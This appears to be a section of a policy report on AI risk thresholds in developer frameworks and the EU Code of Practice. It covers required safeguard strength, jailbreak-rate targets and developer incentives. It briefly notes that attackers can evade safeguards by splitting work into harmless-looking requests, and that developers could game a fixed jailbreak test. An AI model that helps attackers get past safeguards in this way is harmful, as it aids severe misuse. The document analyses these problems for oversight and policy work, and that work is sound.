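The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used two levels of capability. A model reached "High" if it could make existing pathways to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. In cybersecurity, a model could reach "Critical" by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A cyber range comes fairly close to testing this ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that AISI considered the Zero Energy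 results consistent with that rating.

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind combined uplift with scenarios. For biological and similar weapons, the company asked whether a model would, in set scenarios, give attackers with low to moderate resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic's thresholds for these weapons also depend on whom the model helps and what it helps them make.

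The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it asks developers to define risk levels by capability, and lets them add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. It separately asks for safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and retraining, taking into account how the developer releases the model, but it sets no maximum jailbreak rate.

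Capability thresholds are quicker to apply than uplift thresholds, which often require a human trial. Neither shows which step of an attack to defend, so a developer could correctly conclude that its model is dangerous but then strengthen refusals when account monitoring would have prevented more harm.

The AI Security Institute asks a further question, which is how strong safeguards must be for a given level of risk. The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues built for their safety case suggests a way to answer it. To cancel the time an attacker saves by using AI, safeguards must add at least this much delay:

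delay per request = time AI saves ÷ number of requests the attacker needs

If an attacker saved 200 days by making 200 requests, the saving would be one day per request. If the same saving took only ten requests, it would be 20 days per request. A single threshold for jailbreak resistance therefore can't suit every harm, and developers need to study the pathway to each harm before setting its threshold.

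The institute also describes alternatives to relying on safeguards. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without them, or society can prepare for the new abilities, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

### Incentives on both sides

When a measure affects whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to improve its score in the easiest way. If a regulator limited the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% on a fixed set of requests, a developer could meet the limit by training its model to refuse requests like those in the test. This would do little about attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking tasks, as the 2025 espionage group did. The developer could also block a whole subject, which would improve its score but stop legitimate users from getting help with it. Better account monitoring or faster repairs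 might prevent more harm without changing the score.

The case for such a target is that it is hard to dispute. An independent tester can repeat the test, and a developer whose model fails can fix the problem itself. The target also doesn't require guessing how many people want to commit an attack or how patient they are.

Pathway arguments make it easier for developers to excuse weak safeguards. A company can almost always point to another barrier in the pathway, such as the need for laboratory skill, and conclude that its model adds little risk. That conclusion may be true when the company writes its assessment but no longer hold a year later. For example, bad advice held back some novices in Active Site's trial, and newer models have already lowered that barrier.

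Comparison with other models creates a related problem. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, and together these models raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.2 to 3 a year. Each company can truthfully say that strengthening its own safeguards would prevent almost nothing, because attackers could use the other two models. If all three leave their safeguards weak for this reason, the extra 2.8 attacks a year continue, although the companies could prevent most of them by all strengthening their safeguards.

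Anthropic has used different baselines for different questions. Its uplift tests use 2023 tools as the baseline, which makes the added risk look larger. When it disputed the government's order, it compared the jailbroken Fable 5 with other current models, which made the added risk look smaller. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a company that can choose its baseline after seeing the result has an obvious temptation to choose a favorable one. Regulators could reduce that temptation by requiring developers to name the baseline before testing.

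Studying the pathway to harm can also lead a company to protect more than a jailbreak test would require. Anthropic restricted most biology requests on Fable 5 partly because of the model's general scientific ability, and Moonshot weakened a model that it could have released unchanged. Competition pushes companies to protect less, because a developer hears from customers as soon as its safeguards get in their way but may never learn of an attack they prevented.

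A developer that relies on an outside barrier could at least be required to show that someone has tested it recently. Testing would be difficult for a company that doesn't control the DNA suppliers or the networks its model might be used to attack, so governments would have to do much of it or pay for it.
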